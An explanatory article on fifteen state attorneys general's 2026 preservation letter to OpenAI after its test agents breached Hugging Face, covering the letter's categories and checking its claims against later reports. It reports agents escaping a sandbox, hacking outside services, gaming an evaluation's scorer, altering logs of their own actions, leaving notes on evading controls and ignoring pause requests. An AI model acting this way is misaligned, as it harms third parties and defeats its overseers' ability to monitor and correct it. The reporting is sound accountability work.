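# The demand by fifteen Republican attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face breach records

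## The breach and the attorneys general who wrote about it

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of fifteen American states wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about a break-in at another company, Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In July, AI software that OpenAI was testing had got into Hugging Face's computer systems. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to keep eleven categories of records, protect staff who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in.

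### What OpenAI was testing

Hugging Face is a startup that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, as Cameron (2026) explained in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI's staff were running an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, to measure how well models exploit software flaws. They had not intended to test anything at Hugging Face. Such evaluations test agents, which are AI models that someone has set to work on a task through many steps, running commands and using software tools.

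The evaluation used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 problems built from real software flaws. For each problem, an agent receives a known flaw and must write a working attack, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own computers, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running it.

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections for the test. Its public products run with classifiers, automated filters that stop a model from pursuing high-risk hacking. OpenAI (2026) explained that it left these out, and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, to estimate the most the models could do. If a filter interrupts a model halfway through an attack, the score doesn't show what the model could have done without it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also left off monitoring meant to catch an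 agent acting outside its test environment. The reasoning is weaker here, since a monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower a model's score.

With the filters off, safety depended heavily on the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet and other systems. The sandbox failed when the models used a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

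### What the public knew by 3 August

Hugging Face, the victim, spoke first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that it had detected and stopped an intrusion earlier that week, and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials, such as keys and passwords, that Hugging Face's services use. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it.

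On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and called the incident unprecedented. It also wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, though Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies gave different accounts of how the agent got in, and that OpenAI had not stated what data it reached or how long it had access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

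On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The draft is dated 13 July, so the bill did not originate as a response to the breach. Its incident-reporting requirement also excludes events during structured testing, which is how the July breach began.

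Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), published on 24 July, relied on unnamed people familiar with the investigation and on Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. By their account, the agent began trying to leave the sandbox around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July. Its staff found traces of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first discussed the matter on or around 20 July. One source said Hugging Face had called the FBI by then. Three sources also said that OpenAI's technology had already shown signs of strange behaviour by the time of the test.

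An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI says its own team discovered the activity, while Reuters reported that the team did so late. These accounts can both be true, because staff may have found the traces themselves but looked for them only because Hugging Face had gone public. Reuters could not establish what prompted the search.

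The most detailed account before the letter again came from Hugging Face, in a technical timeline titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates it to 27 July. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) linked to it as newly released on 28 July, when he was still waiting for OpenAI's side of the escape. Its summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced on his blog in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation by stealing its solutions.

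Most later accounts repeated the figure of 17,600, which counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. The count starts two days before the agent got into Hugging Face, and most of the actions failed, as Forlini noted. The figure reflects how persistently the agent worked, but it is a poor measure of harm. The only customer content the agent read was some operational records of searches and five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agent had administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could change private source code, so it could have done much more.

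On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, after finding exposed login details. The same day an executive of Modal Labs, which runs other firms' software, confirmed that the agent had broken into a customer's assets on its platform. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) presented this as the hacking of a second company. Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that the weak point was something the customer had left open.

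In its updates, OpenAI also described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and wrote that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 29 July it named the outside organisations helping it: the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which were to assess how the models had behaved. It had already promised a technical report in the coming weeks.

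Altman received a bipartisan letter from Congress before the states' letter. On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and senior minority member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to ask OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They said the incident raised serious questions about how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments, and they were troubled by the company's apparent failure to detect the activity as it happened. They did not list questions or ask OpenAI to preserve records.

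Several facts were still not public when the attorneys general wrote. Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly when the company had realised its models were responsible. The FBI had declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had reminded Fortune that the company had spoken of a combination of models and named only two of them.

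Hugging Face could not fill these gaps. Its engineers had worked from their own platform's records and from logs recovered from an outside system that the agent had used as a base. For the days before the escape, they depended on OpenAI. The closest record of those days would be the transcripts, each of which stores one agent's reasoning, commands and results from a single run. OpenAI controlled whether such records survived, so a request to preserve them was more than a formality. OpenAI's technical report and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research did not come out until 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

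### The fifteen signatories

The attorneys general who signed the letter were Brenna Bird of Iowa, Steve Marshall of Alabama, Tim Griffin of Arkansas, James Uthmeier of Florida, Raúl Labrador of Idaho, Todd Rokita of Indiana, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Catherine Hanaway of Missouri, Austin Knudsen of Montana, Mike Hilgers of Nebraska, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, Alan Wilson of South Carolina, Ken Paxton of Texas and Derek Brown of Utah. Some secondary reports list the wrong states. The attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its offices, did not sign. The letter does not mention party, but *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) identified the group as Republican.

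Bird led the coalition. In her office's press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), she accused OpenAI of playing down the breach and being vague with the public about it.

### What a state attorney general can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. The exact powers vary by state, but the office typically advises state agencies, represents the state in court, brings civil suits in its name and acts for the public in fields such as consumer protection, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do*. Its criminal work is mostly appeals. On the day of the letter, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Federal prosecutors bring charges under that law.

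Attorneys general can also investigate, for example by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or answer questions. If the evidence supports a case, they can sue under state law and ask a court for compensation or for an injunction, an order that makes a company change its conduct. Many cases end earlier, in a settlement.

State attorneys general can investigate without a complaint from the victim. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Handling Consumer Protection Matters* lists media reports among the ordinary ways a case begins, along with consumer complaints and tips from other agencies. The states could therefore investigate despite Delangue's goodwill towards OpenAI, and the fifteen based their account of the breach on public reporting. The same paper lists the factors that decide whether an office pursues a case. Some favoured action here, such as the seriousness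 of the conduct and the chance that it would continue. The breadth of harm to consumers weighed against it, since according to the public record in early August, the agent had read very little that belonged to customers.

The letter of 3 August came before any formal step of this kind. Its central part is a preservation demand, an instruction to a possible defendant to keep evidence. The demand notified OpenAI that fifteen offices were reviewing the matter and might want the documents later, but it was not a court order and did not require the company to show the states any documents.

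### Why they signed together

Attorneys general have acted jointly against companies since the late 1970s. Doing so lets them share the work and win terms that can apply in every participating state, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called joint investigations a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources, the law firm Kelley Drye reported in *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022).

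The largest example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, under which cigarette makers have paid the states more than $200 billion. A case closer to OpenAI's is that of Equifax, a consumer credit company, which announced in 2017 that a data breach had affected nearly 150 million consumers. A coalition of attorneys general investigated its security and found that it had known of a critical flaw and had not fixed it. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* recounts that fifty attorneys general then agreed to a settlement that included a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states and a list of changes to the company's security. The case differs from OpenAI's in that Equifax had failed to protect data it held about consumers, while OpenAI's models had broken into somebody else's systems.

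Joint letters are a milder tool, and they sometimes work without a lawsuit. In 2021, attorneys general from both parties urged Facebook to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for children. Federal officials also pressed the company, and it dropped the plan. A letter may also concern a matter on which its signatories could not sue. In *AG 101* (2024), Tierney writes that attorneys general use the office as a "bully pulpit", a platform for taking public positions, on issues where they may have no power to take legal action.

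The fifteen attorneys general sent a joint letter, but each kept separate powers under their own state's law. Any of them could go further alone, as Alabama did when it later sent OpenAI a subpoena.

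## What the letter demands, item by item

In the letter, which went out on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General, the fifteen attorneys general first ask OpenAI to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information". They then list eleven categories, each of which opens with the words "All materials relating in any way to". In shortened form, the categories are:

1. the July breach of Hugging Face, including the use of other accounts or services as part of it
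2. OpenAI's discovery or awareness of the breach
3. the "pre-release model" involved in the breach
4. any internal review, internal investigation or public statements about the breach
5. cases where models found and used publicly exposed login details on other services
6. current or past evaluations that prompt OpenAI's models to carry out advanced attacks, including any use of ExploitGym
7. any prior incident in which an OpenAI model or agent got into a computer, network or online service without authorisation
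8. any instance in which a model or agent left notes apparently for future versions of itself, and what OpenAI did about it
9. any policy, practice or oversight to ensure the safety of any evaluation of OpenAI's models
10. concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing, such as more human monitoring
11. OpenAI personnel who were involved in any of these topics or knew of them

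The attorneys general introduce the list with "among other things", so OpenAI could not safely delete a record just because it fits none of the eleven descriptions.

### What falls inside each category and what may not

Categories 1, 2 and 4 concern the July breach, how OpenAI found out about it, and what the company then investigated and told the public. They include the internal logs in which staff found traces of the escape, and drafts of the company's 21 July post. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also got into a few accounts during other evaluations. Records of those break-ins arguably fall outside these three categories, because category 1 covers other accounts only if the agent used them as part of the July breach. Those records come under category 5.

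Category 4 also covers the notes of lawyers who worked on the internal investigation. OpenAI could probably refuse to hand these over, since the law protects confidential communications between lawyer and client as "privileged", but it should still keep them. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), a guide from an American legal research institute, cites court decisions that extend the duty to preserve to privileged material.

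Category 3 covers everything about the unreleased model, whether or not it relates to the breach. That plausibly includes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the attorneys general ask for "data" as well as documents. OpenAI had already encrypted the model, so preserving usable weights also requires keeping the key. The category also covers the model's training records, which turned out to be relevant because OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model had trained during a period when agents already had unintended internet access. Training records for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, arguably fall outside this category, although its transcripts from the breach come under category 1.

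Categories 5, 6 and 7 extend to other incidents and tests. The attorneys general based categories 5 and 6 on OpenAI's own sentences but broadened the wording. OpenAI had written of cases where "the models" used exposed login details, and category 5 changes this to "[any] models". OpenAI had described the July test as "an internal evaluation", and category 6 makes this plural, adds "current or past" and drops "internal".

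Read literally, the letter's preservation demand covers records of hacking tests that outside organisations run on OpenAI's models, but its request to stop such tests covers only "internal" ones, meaning OpenAI's own. The drafters may not have intended the difference, but it matters in practice because outside tests had also gone wrong. A letter to Altman from 29 members of the House of Representatives, posted by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), describes two cases. The UK's AI Security Institute had revealed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had found a separate case of models reaching the internet.

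Category 7 applies to "any computer", which includes OpenAI's own, so it covers an incident described in the technical report. From 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took control of a service within OpenAI's research systems, and on 4 July their heavy use made it fail. Staff took the service offline the next day and preserved its storage, about a month before the attorneys general wrote. An incident on 8 May arguably falls outside all three categories. An agent working on a spreadsheet task in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed, so it used no exposed login and broke into nothing, and the run was not a hacking evaluation.

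Category 8, on the notes, quotes the Reuters report of 24 July. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which summarises that report, attributes the account of the notes to three unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not link the notes to the breach. OpenAI would have to keep the notes even if they had nothing to do with the breach, because the category covers any instance. It includes a file telling later versions of an agent how to get free of the company's controls, but arguably not a note to a different agent running at the same time, because that agent is not a future version of the one that wrote the note.

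That gap covers a good deal of material. According to the technical report, agents had been leaving one another notes without permission since May, on a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems. The first notes were requests for files. Category 1 already covers messages that agents exchanged during the July breach, so the gap mainly affects the earlier ones, which a careful lawyer would also keep.

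Categories 9 and 10 deal with safety policies and complaints. Category 9 refers to "any evaluation", so it covers the rules for a test of medical knowledge as well as those for a hacking test. It would also cover a decision that the technical report mentions. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated a security alert, traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop. Category 10 would cover an engineer's message asking for someone to watch the tests overnight. It would also cover a warning from outside the company, because the attorneys general did not limit it to complaints from staff. A complaint that ChatGPT gives its users bad advice arguably falls outside both categories, because it concerns a product in use and not testing.

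Category 11 is the widest if read literally. It covers everything relating in any way to personnel who were involved in the other topics or knew of them, and after the 21 July post, presumably almost everyone at OpenAI knew of the breach. The category includes the duty rota for 9 to 13 July. Its wording also covers an engineer's health insurance form, but OpenAI could fairly leave that out because the attorneys general ask only for "potentially relevant" material.

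### "Relating in any way" and the missing dates

The health insurance form shows how broad the phrase "relating in any way" is. The phrase covers records of the breach itself, such as a log of the agent's commands inside Hugging Face. It also covers documents that only relate to the breach, such as an invoice for the computers that ran the test or a calendar entry for a meeting where somebody mentioned the breach.

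Courts have considered similar wording in orders to produce documents. In *Orchestrate HR, Inc. et al v. Blue Cross Blue Shield Kansas* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2023), an insurer had subpoenaed a university that was not a party to the lawsuit. Judge Daniel Crabtree explained that a phrase such as "relating to" makes a request too broad if it is attached to a large category, but not necessarily if it is attached to a specific event or type of document. He struck "relating in any way to COVID-19" but allowed "relating to" for the submission of insurance claims for COVID-19 services. He also rejected requests for documents "regarding" too broad a set of documents or people.

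The categories on the July breach and its discovery would probably pass that test because they concern one event. Category 9, on the safety of any evaluation, and category 11, on personnel, would probably struggle to pass. Riff (2026), a supervising judge in Los Angeles, is even harsher on broad requests in *Fixing our broken civil discovery culture*. He calls requests for "any and all" writings "relating to" something "virtually limitless" and expects recipients not to take them literally. He recommends narrow categories, realistic time periods and the words that people in the business use.

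Both judges were dealing with the production of documents, which takes more work than preserving them. Somebody has to find each document, read it and decide whether it is privileged before producing it, while preserving it mostly means not deleting it. The attorneys general also had a good reason to write broadly, because they could not know what records OpenAI had and could not obtain deleted ones later. But storage costs money, and four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that these produce enormous amounts of data. The letter offers little guidance on which of that data matters.

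No category has an explicit start date, which is a bigger practical problem than the phrase. The categories on the July breach have an event to count from, but their starting point is still uncertain. A lawyer who told staff to keep everything from 1 July onwards would have left out the start of the June incident and the message board's first weeks. OpenAI's technical report treats both as relevant background to the breach, and begins that background with the failed attempt of 8 May. Category 3 presumably goes back to the first work on the unreleased model. Categories 5 to 10 have no starting point at all, and category 11 depends on the rest.

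The letter sets no end date either. OpenAI was still investigating on 3 August, so it was creating new category 4 records every day, including drafts of the technical report.

The attorneys general did not define their terms until the subpoena of 20 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) names six OpenAI entities and counts each differing draft as a separate document. It defines the breach as the events in two published accounts, plus any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model in July 2026. It defines "relating to" broadly, as "relevant in any way to the subject matter in question".

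### What the attorneys general ask and what they demand

The attorneys general "ask" OpenAI to preserve records. They "further demand" that it take steps to ensure that no staff face adverse action for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. They then "ask" it to "immediately cease and desist" from internal evaluations of the kind that led to the breach. The word "further" suggests that they considered the preservation request a demand too, so the difference between "ask" and "demand" matters little.

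The attorneys general attach a specific warning only to the request to preserve records, saying that failure "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to keep, and a court can penalise it. Sanctions are only a possibility, and only if there is a lawsuit, and the warning's force depends on when the duty to keep evidence begins. For the demands about staff and tests, the attorneys general name no penalty and say only that they will take "all steps necessary" to protect their states.

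The request to stop testing is also narrower than much of the coverage suggested, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out. It covers only hacking tests that involve advanced exploitation through complex attack paths, so OpenAI could still run other tests, including other hacking tests. The attorneys general write that the tests pose an imminent risk "unless and until" OpenAI shows that it can run them in a controlled and responsible way, which implies that the company could resume them once it has done so. They don't explain what OpenAI would have to show, or who would judge it.

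The letter demands all of this immediately but sets no deadline. It contains no questions and does not require OpenAI to hand anything over, or even to reply. The House members' letter of 10 August, by contrast, contains 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, asks OpenAI to release its logs publicly, and sets a deadline of 24 August. It does not ask OpenAI to preserve anything.

Some reporters blurred the difference between preserving records and requesting them. Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, first correctly described a demand to preserve records, but then described a letter "requesting documents". OpenAI's response was also slightly inaccurate. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, a spokesperson said the company took the officials' questions seriously and would give them its technical report, but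 the officials had not asked any questions or requested the report. The same article calls the letter the standard first step before litigation. That is a fair description of such letters in general, but as Mack noted, the attorneys general had not announced a lawsuit.

### What is only in the press releases

The Iowa Attorney General's press release describes a coalition "demanding transparency and accountability", but neither word appears in the letter. Bird's charge that OpenAI had played down the breach also appears only in the release. The closest item in the letter is category 4, which covers materials on OpenAI's public statements. An investigator would look for evidence of playing the breach down in drafts of those statements and emails about them. But the letter does not ask OpenAI to be more open with the public, and OpenAI could meet its demands about records by keeping them all,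 without publishing anything more.

Other offices described the letter's requests as demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition is demanding preservation, which the letter requests. It also lists Alaska instead of Arkansas among the signatories. When announcing the subpoena on 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) called the request to stop the tests a demand and one of the letter's key points. The letter's own text is therefore the better source for anyone who has to comply with it or judge whether OpenAI did.

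### A checklist for the day the letter arrives

Based on the letter, a recipient's lawyer could take the following steps on the first day. The Sedona Conference stresses that the federal rules call for reasonable steps to preserve electronic records, not perfection, so it helps to write down each step and the reason for it.

1. Send the letter to the general counsel and record when it arrived. The attorneys general addressed it to the chief executive.
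2. Issue a litigation hold, an internal instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a legal case, and attach the eleven categories. Then check that people follow it. The Sedona Conference cites a 2018 case in which a court faulted a health centre because its lawyer had issued a hold and neglected to oversee it.
3. Switch off automatic deletion, beginning with whatever expires soonest. Logs, transcripts and chat messages are likely candidates. List anything that has already gone.
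4. Copy the affected test systems before engineers repair or wipe them, including any notes that agents left there.
5. Keep the unreleased model's weights, the encryption key and the training records.
6. Identify the staff whose records matter. Include the people who wrote the public statements as well as those who ran the test, and copy the files of anyone about to leave.
7. Ask outside advisers to keep their records too. For OpenAI these were CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research.
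8. Choose a start date for each category. Move it back if the investigation turns up something earlier.
9. Keep privileged documents, and mark them so that nobody hands them over by mistake.
10. Tell managers to consult the lawyers before they dismiss or discipline anyone who has raised a concern.
11. List every current or planned evaluation that fits the description in the letter. Ask senior management to decide whether to stop each one.
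12. Consider a short reply to the Iowa office that confirms the hold and proposes limits for the vaguest categories. No documents need to go with it.

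## How the letter's account of the breach held up

The attorneys general wrote their letter on 3 August without inside information, basing their account on Reuters' report of 24 July, other news coverage, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI's technical report and the analysis by METR and Redwood Research, both published on 26 August, make it possible to check the letter claim by claim.

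OpenAI was describing its own conduct six days after the date of Alabama's subpoena, so its admissions are more credible than its reassurances. METR and Redwood Research had a limited view because they relied on OpenAI for their material and looked mainly at a single week in July.

### One agent acted: corrected

The attorneys general wrote of "OpenAI's agent", in the singular, as Reuters had. But the investigators found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They were among 1,200 agents that had earlier sent a total of 70,000 messages on the message board inside OpenAI's systems.

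An agent in this count is one run of a model on one task, so hundreds of agents could run on the same model. METR found that agents kept joining as the attack went on. Within hours of one agent finding a way to get files out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it.

OpenAI described how the agents divided the work in a summary that accompanied its technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some looked for security flaws, some for login details, and some coordinated the rest. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task and stopped, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the House members'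 letter of 10 August, pointed out in a letter to Altman on 2 September that none of these agents had alerted a human (Casar, 2026).

The letter's use of the singular therefore understated what happened. It could also mislead someone who has to preserve the records, because no single transcript covers the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The investigators' count of agents presumably leaves out any that used only the earlier version of the message board, in May and June.

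### The aim was to steal an answer key: corrected

The attorneys general wrote that the intrusion "was intended to steal an answer key". Both companies had said much the same in July, and before the August reports came out, The Decoder still described the goal as stealing test solutions.

METR and Redwood Research reached a different conclusion. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to produce a "flag", hidden text meant to prove that its attack worked. The investigators told Fortune that before the agents attacked Hugging Face, they had already found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and had confirmed this within hours of finding one another on the message board.

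The agents were still unsure whether the answers would count. According to OpenAI, some had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which describe a scorer that checks whether the flag is correct and whether the agent found it by using the intended flaw. The agents had not used the intended flaw, so they expected to fail the second check. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This was the most common reason METR found when it reviewed the reasoning of agents that joined the attack.

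OpenAI's publications of 26 August differ in emphasis. OpenAI still wrote in the technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It called this a primary driver in the summary, but added that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept going because of how they thought the test was graded. They were wrong about the grading. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

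The answer-key explanation is partly right. On 8 July agents asked on the message board for material related to the evaluation. On 9 July one of them broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, hoping that an earlier run there had solved its task. Agents later downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a related test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The search for answers probably explains why the agents looked outside OpenAI, while the scorer explains most of what they did at Hugging Face.

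Either way, the attorneys general were right that the agents were trying to cheat. Their phrase "safety evaluation" is also fair, because OpenAI uses ExploitGym's results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

The corrected motive matters for the evidence because the agents' efforts to deceive the scorer included tampering with records. METR and Redwood Research described a large effort by the agents to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Anyone who later relies on the transcripts will want to test OpenAI's claims.

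### OpenAI did not notice: confirmed

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI did not know about the escape during the attack, and that it traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected it. OpenAI's timeline confirms this.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity involving accounts in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. At that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

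OpenAI staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, when they found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored in an account on another service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the next day.

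The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before the alert of 19 July. Agents had since turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and that activity set off the alert. OpenAI's account therefore contains no sign that its monitoring ever detected the Hugging Face intrusion. The link was discovered seven days after the intrusion ended and twelve days after the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July.

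Reuters could not establish what had prompted OpenAI's staff to search their logs, but OpenAI says it was the alert. OpenAI's July claim that its own security team had discovered the activity is true in a narrow sense, because the team found what the agents were doing inside OpenAI but needed Hugging Face's information to recognise the rest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, reported that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

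Reuters seems to have missed one contact. It reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, but OpenAI dates its customer enquiry to 17 July. This may be one of the "several inaccuracies" that OpenAI complained of but never listed. The earlier contact doesn't help OpenAI much, because it was still asking as a possible victim.

OpenAI also wrote that it had noticed so little because the monitors that read its agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It said its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably a best case, because OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what the misconduct looked like.

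### Two models took part: confirmed

The attorneys general named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI confirmed in August that the intrusion involved two models, which settled the doubt Brockman raised in July.

The unreleased model carried out most of the breach. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 and describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its training had emphasised persistence and collaboration between agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. One ran its own code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an attack that another agent had worked out. A second copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and others used the message board.

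The attorneys general got one detail wrong. They quoted Reuters' description of a single agent "powered by two" models, but OpenAI reported that each agent ran on one model or the other. Anyone sorting the transcripts can therefore separate the runs by model.

The technical report also describes an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face, involving a third model. On 19 July, agents running on this internal model regained administrator access to a service inside OpenAI. The model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release. On 28 July, OpenAI had stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The statement was accurate, but it didn't mention the third model's attack on OpenAI's own systems. Records of that attack fall more clearly under the letter's category 7, which covers prior intrusions into any computer,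 than under category 3, which covers the unreleased model in the breach.

### The smaller claims

The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories made several further factual claims in passing.

| Claim in the letter | Status | What later came out |
|---|---|---|
| The model got into "several computer networks" | Confirmed | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems, which the attorneys general did not know. |
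| OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was secure | Corrected | OpenAI wrote that it had tested and validated the sandbox. But agents had already taken over a service connected to it in late June, and the repairs of early July did not hold. |
| The agent carried out more than 17,000 actions | Confirmed | Hugging Face counted about 17,600, which it attributed to many short runs. |
| The agent found logins for four other services | Confirmed | OpenAI reported four accounts on four services. Agents used two to support the attack and only read from the other two. |
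| Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew its own role | Unresolved | Hugging Face confirmed a report to law enforcement. Only an unnamed source of Reuters specified the FBI. |
| Tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up | Unresolved | The claim rests on four unnamed people. OpenAI did not address it directly in its August publications. |

### Monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests: unresolved

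This is the weakest of the letter's main claims. Reuters attributed it to one unnamed person and said it could not establish a link with the July breach. The attorneys general quoted the Reuters sentence but left out both qualifications.

The sentence also leaves open who disconnected the monitoring. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post published before OpenAI's fuller account, takes it to mean that models did, though a footnote allows that developers might have disabled the systems, perhaps by accident. The difference would matter to an investigator, because OpenAI had early evidence of agents removing their own oversight if the models did it, while the problem was how people ran the tests if staff did.

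In its first public reply, on 25 July, OpenAI acknowledged "speculative details circulating" about the incident, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported, but did not say which details it meant. The House members then asked OpenAI, in the letter posted by the Office of Rep. Casar, to describe each case of disconnected monitoring and to state whether models had disabled or evaded any controls themselves. OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to published documents. Two days later Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" the cases, and asked for full answers by 15 September. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the question publicly since.

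Two facts in the August reports bear on whether monitoring was disconnected, but neither confirms that it was. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the July evaluations, but not applying monitors to a test is different from disconnecting them. On 19 July, after the breach, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, but OpenAI did not report that the agents used the credentials to switch anything off. The monitoring systems' settings and change histories would be the best evidence of what happened in the earlier tests, and they fall under category 9, on safety policies and oversight.

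### OpenAI had warning: confirmed on better evidence

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", citing the notes, the disconnected monitoring and the overworked staff, all described by unnamed sources. OpenAI later confirmed more direct warnings, which the attorneys general could not have known about on 3 August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
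| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. | OpenAI described no response at the time. |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and heavy agent activity continued. |
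| 5 July | After a service had failed the night before, a further alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired and rebuilt it, and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. |

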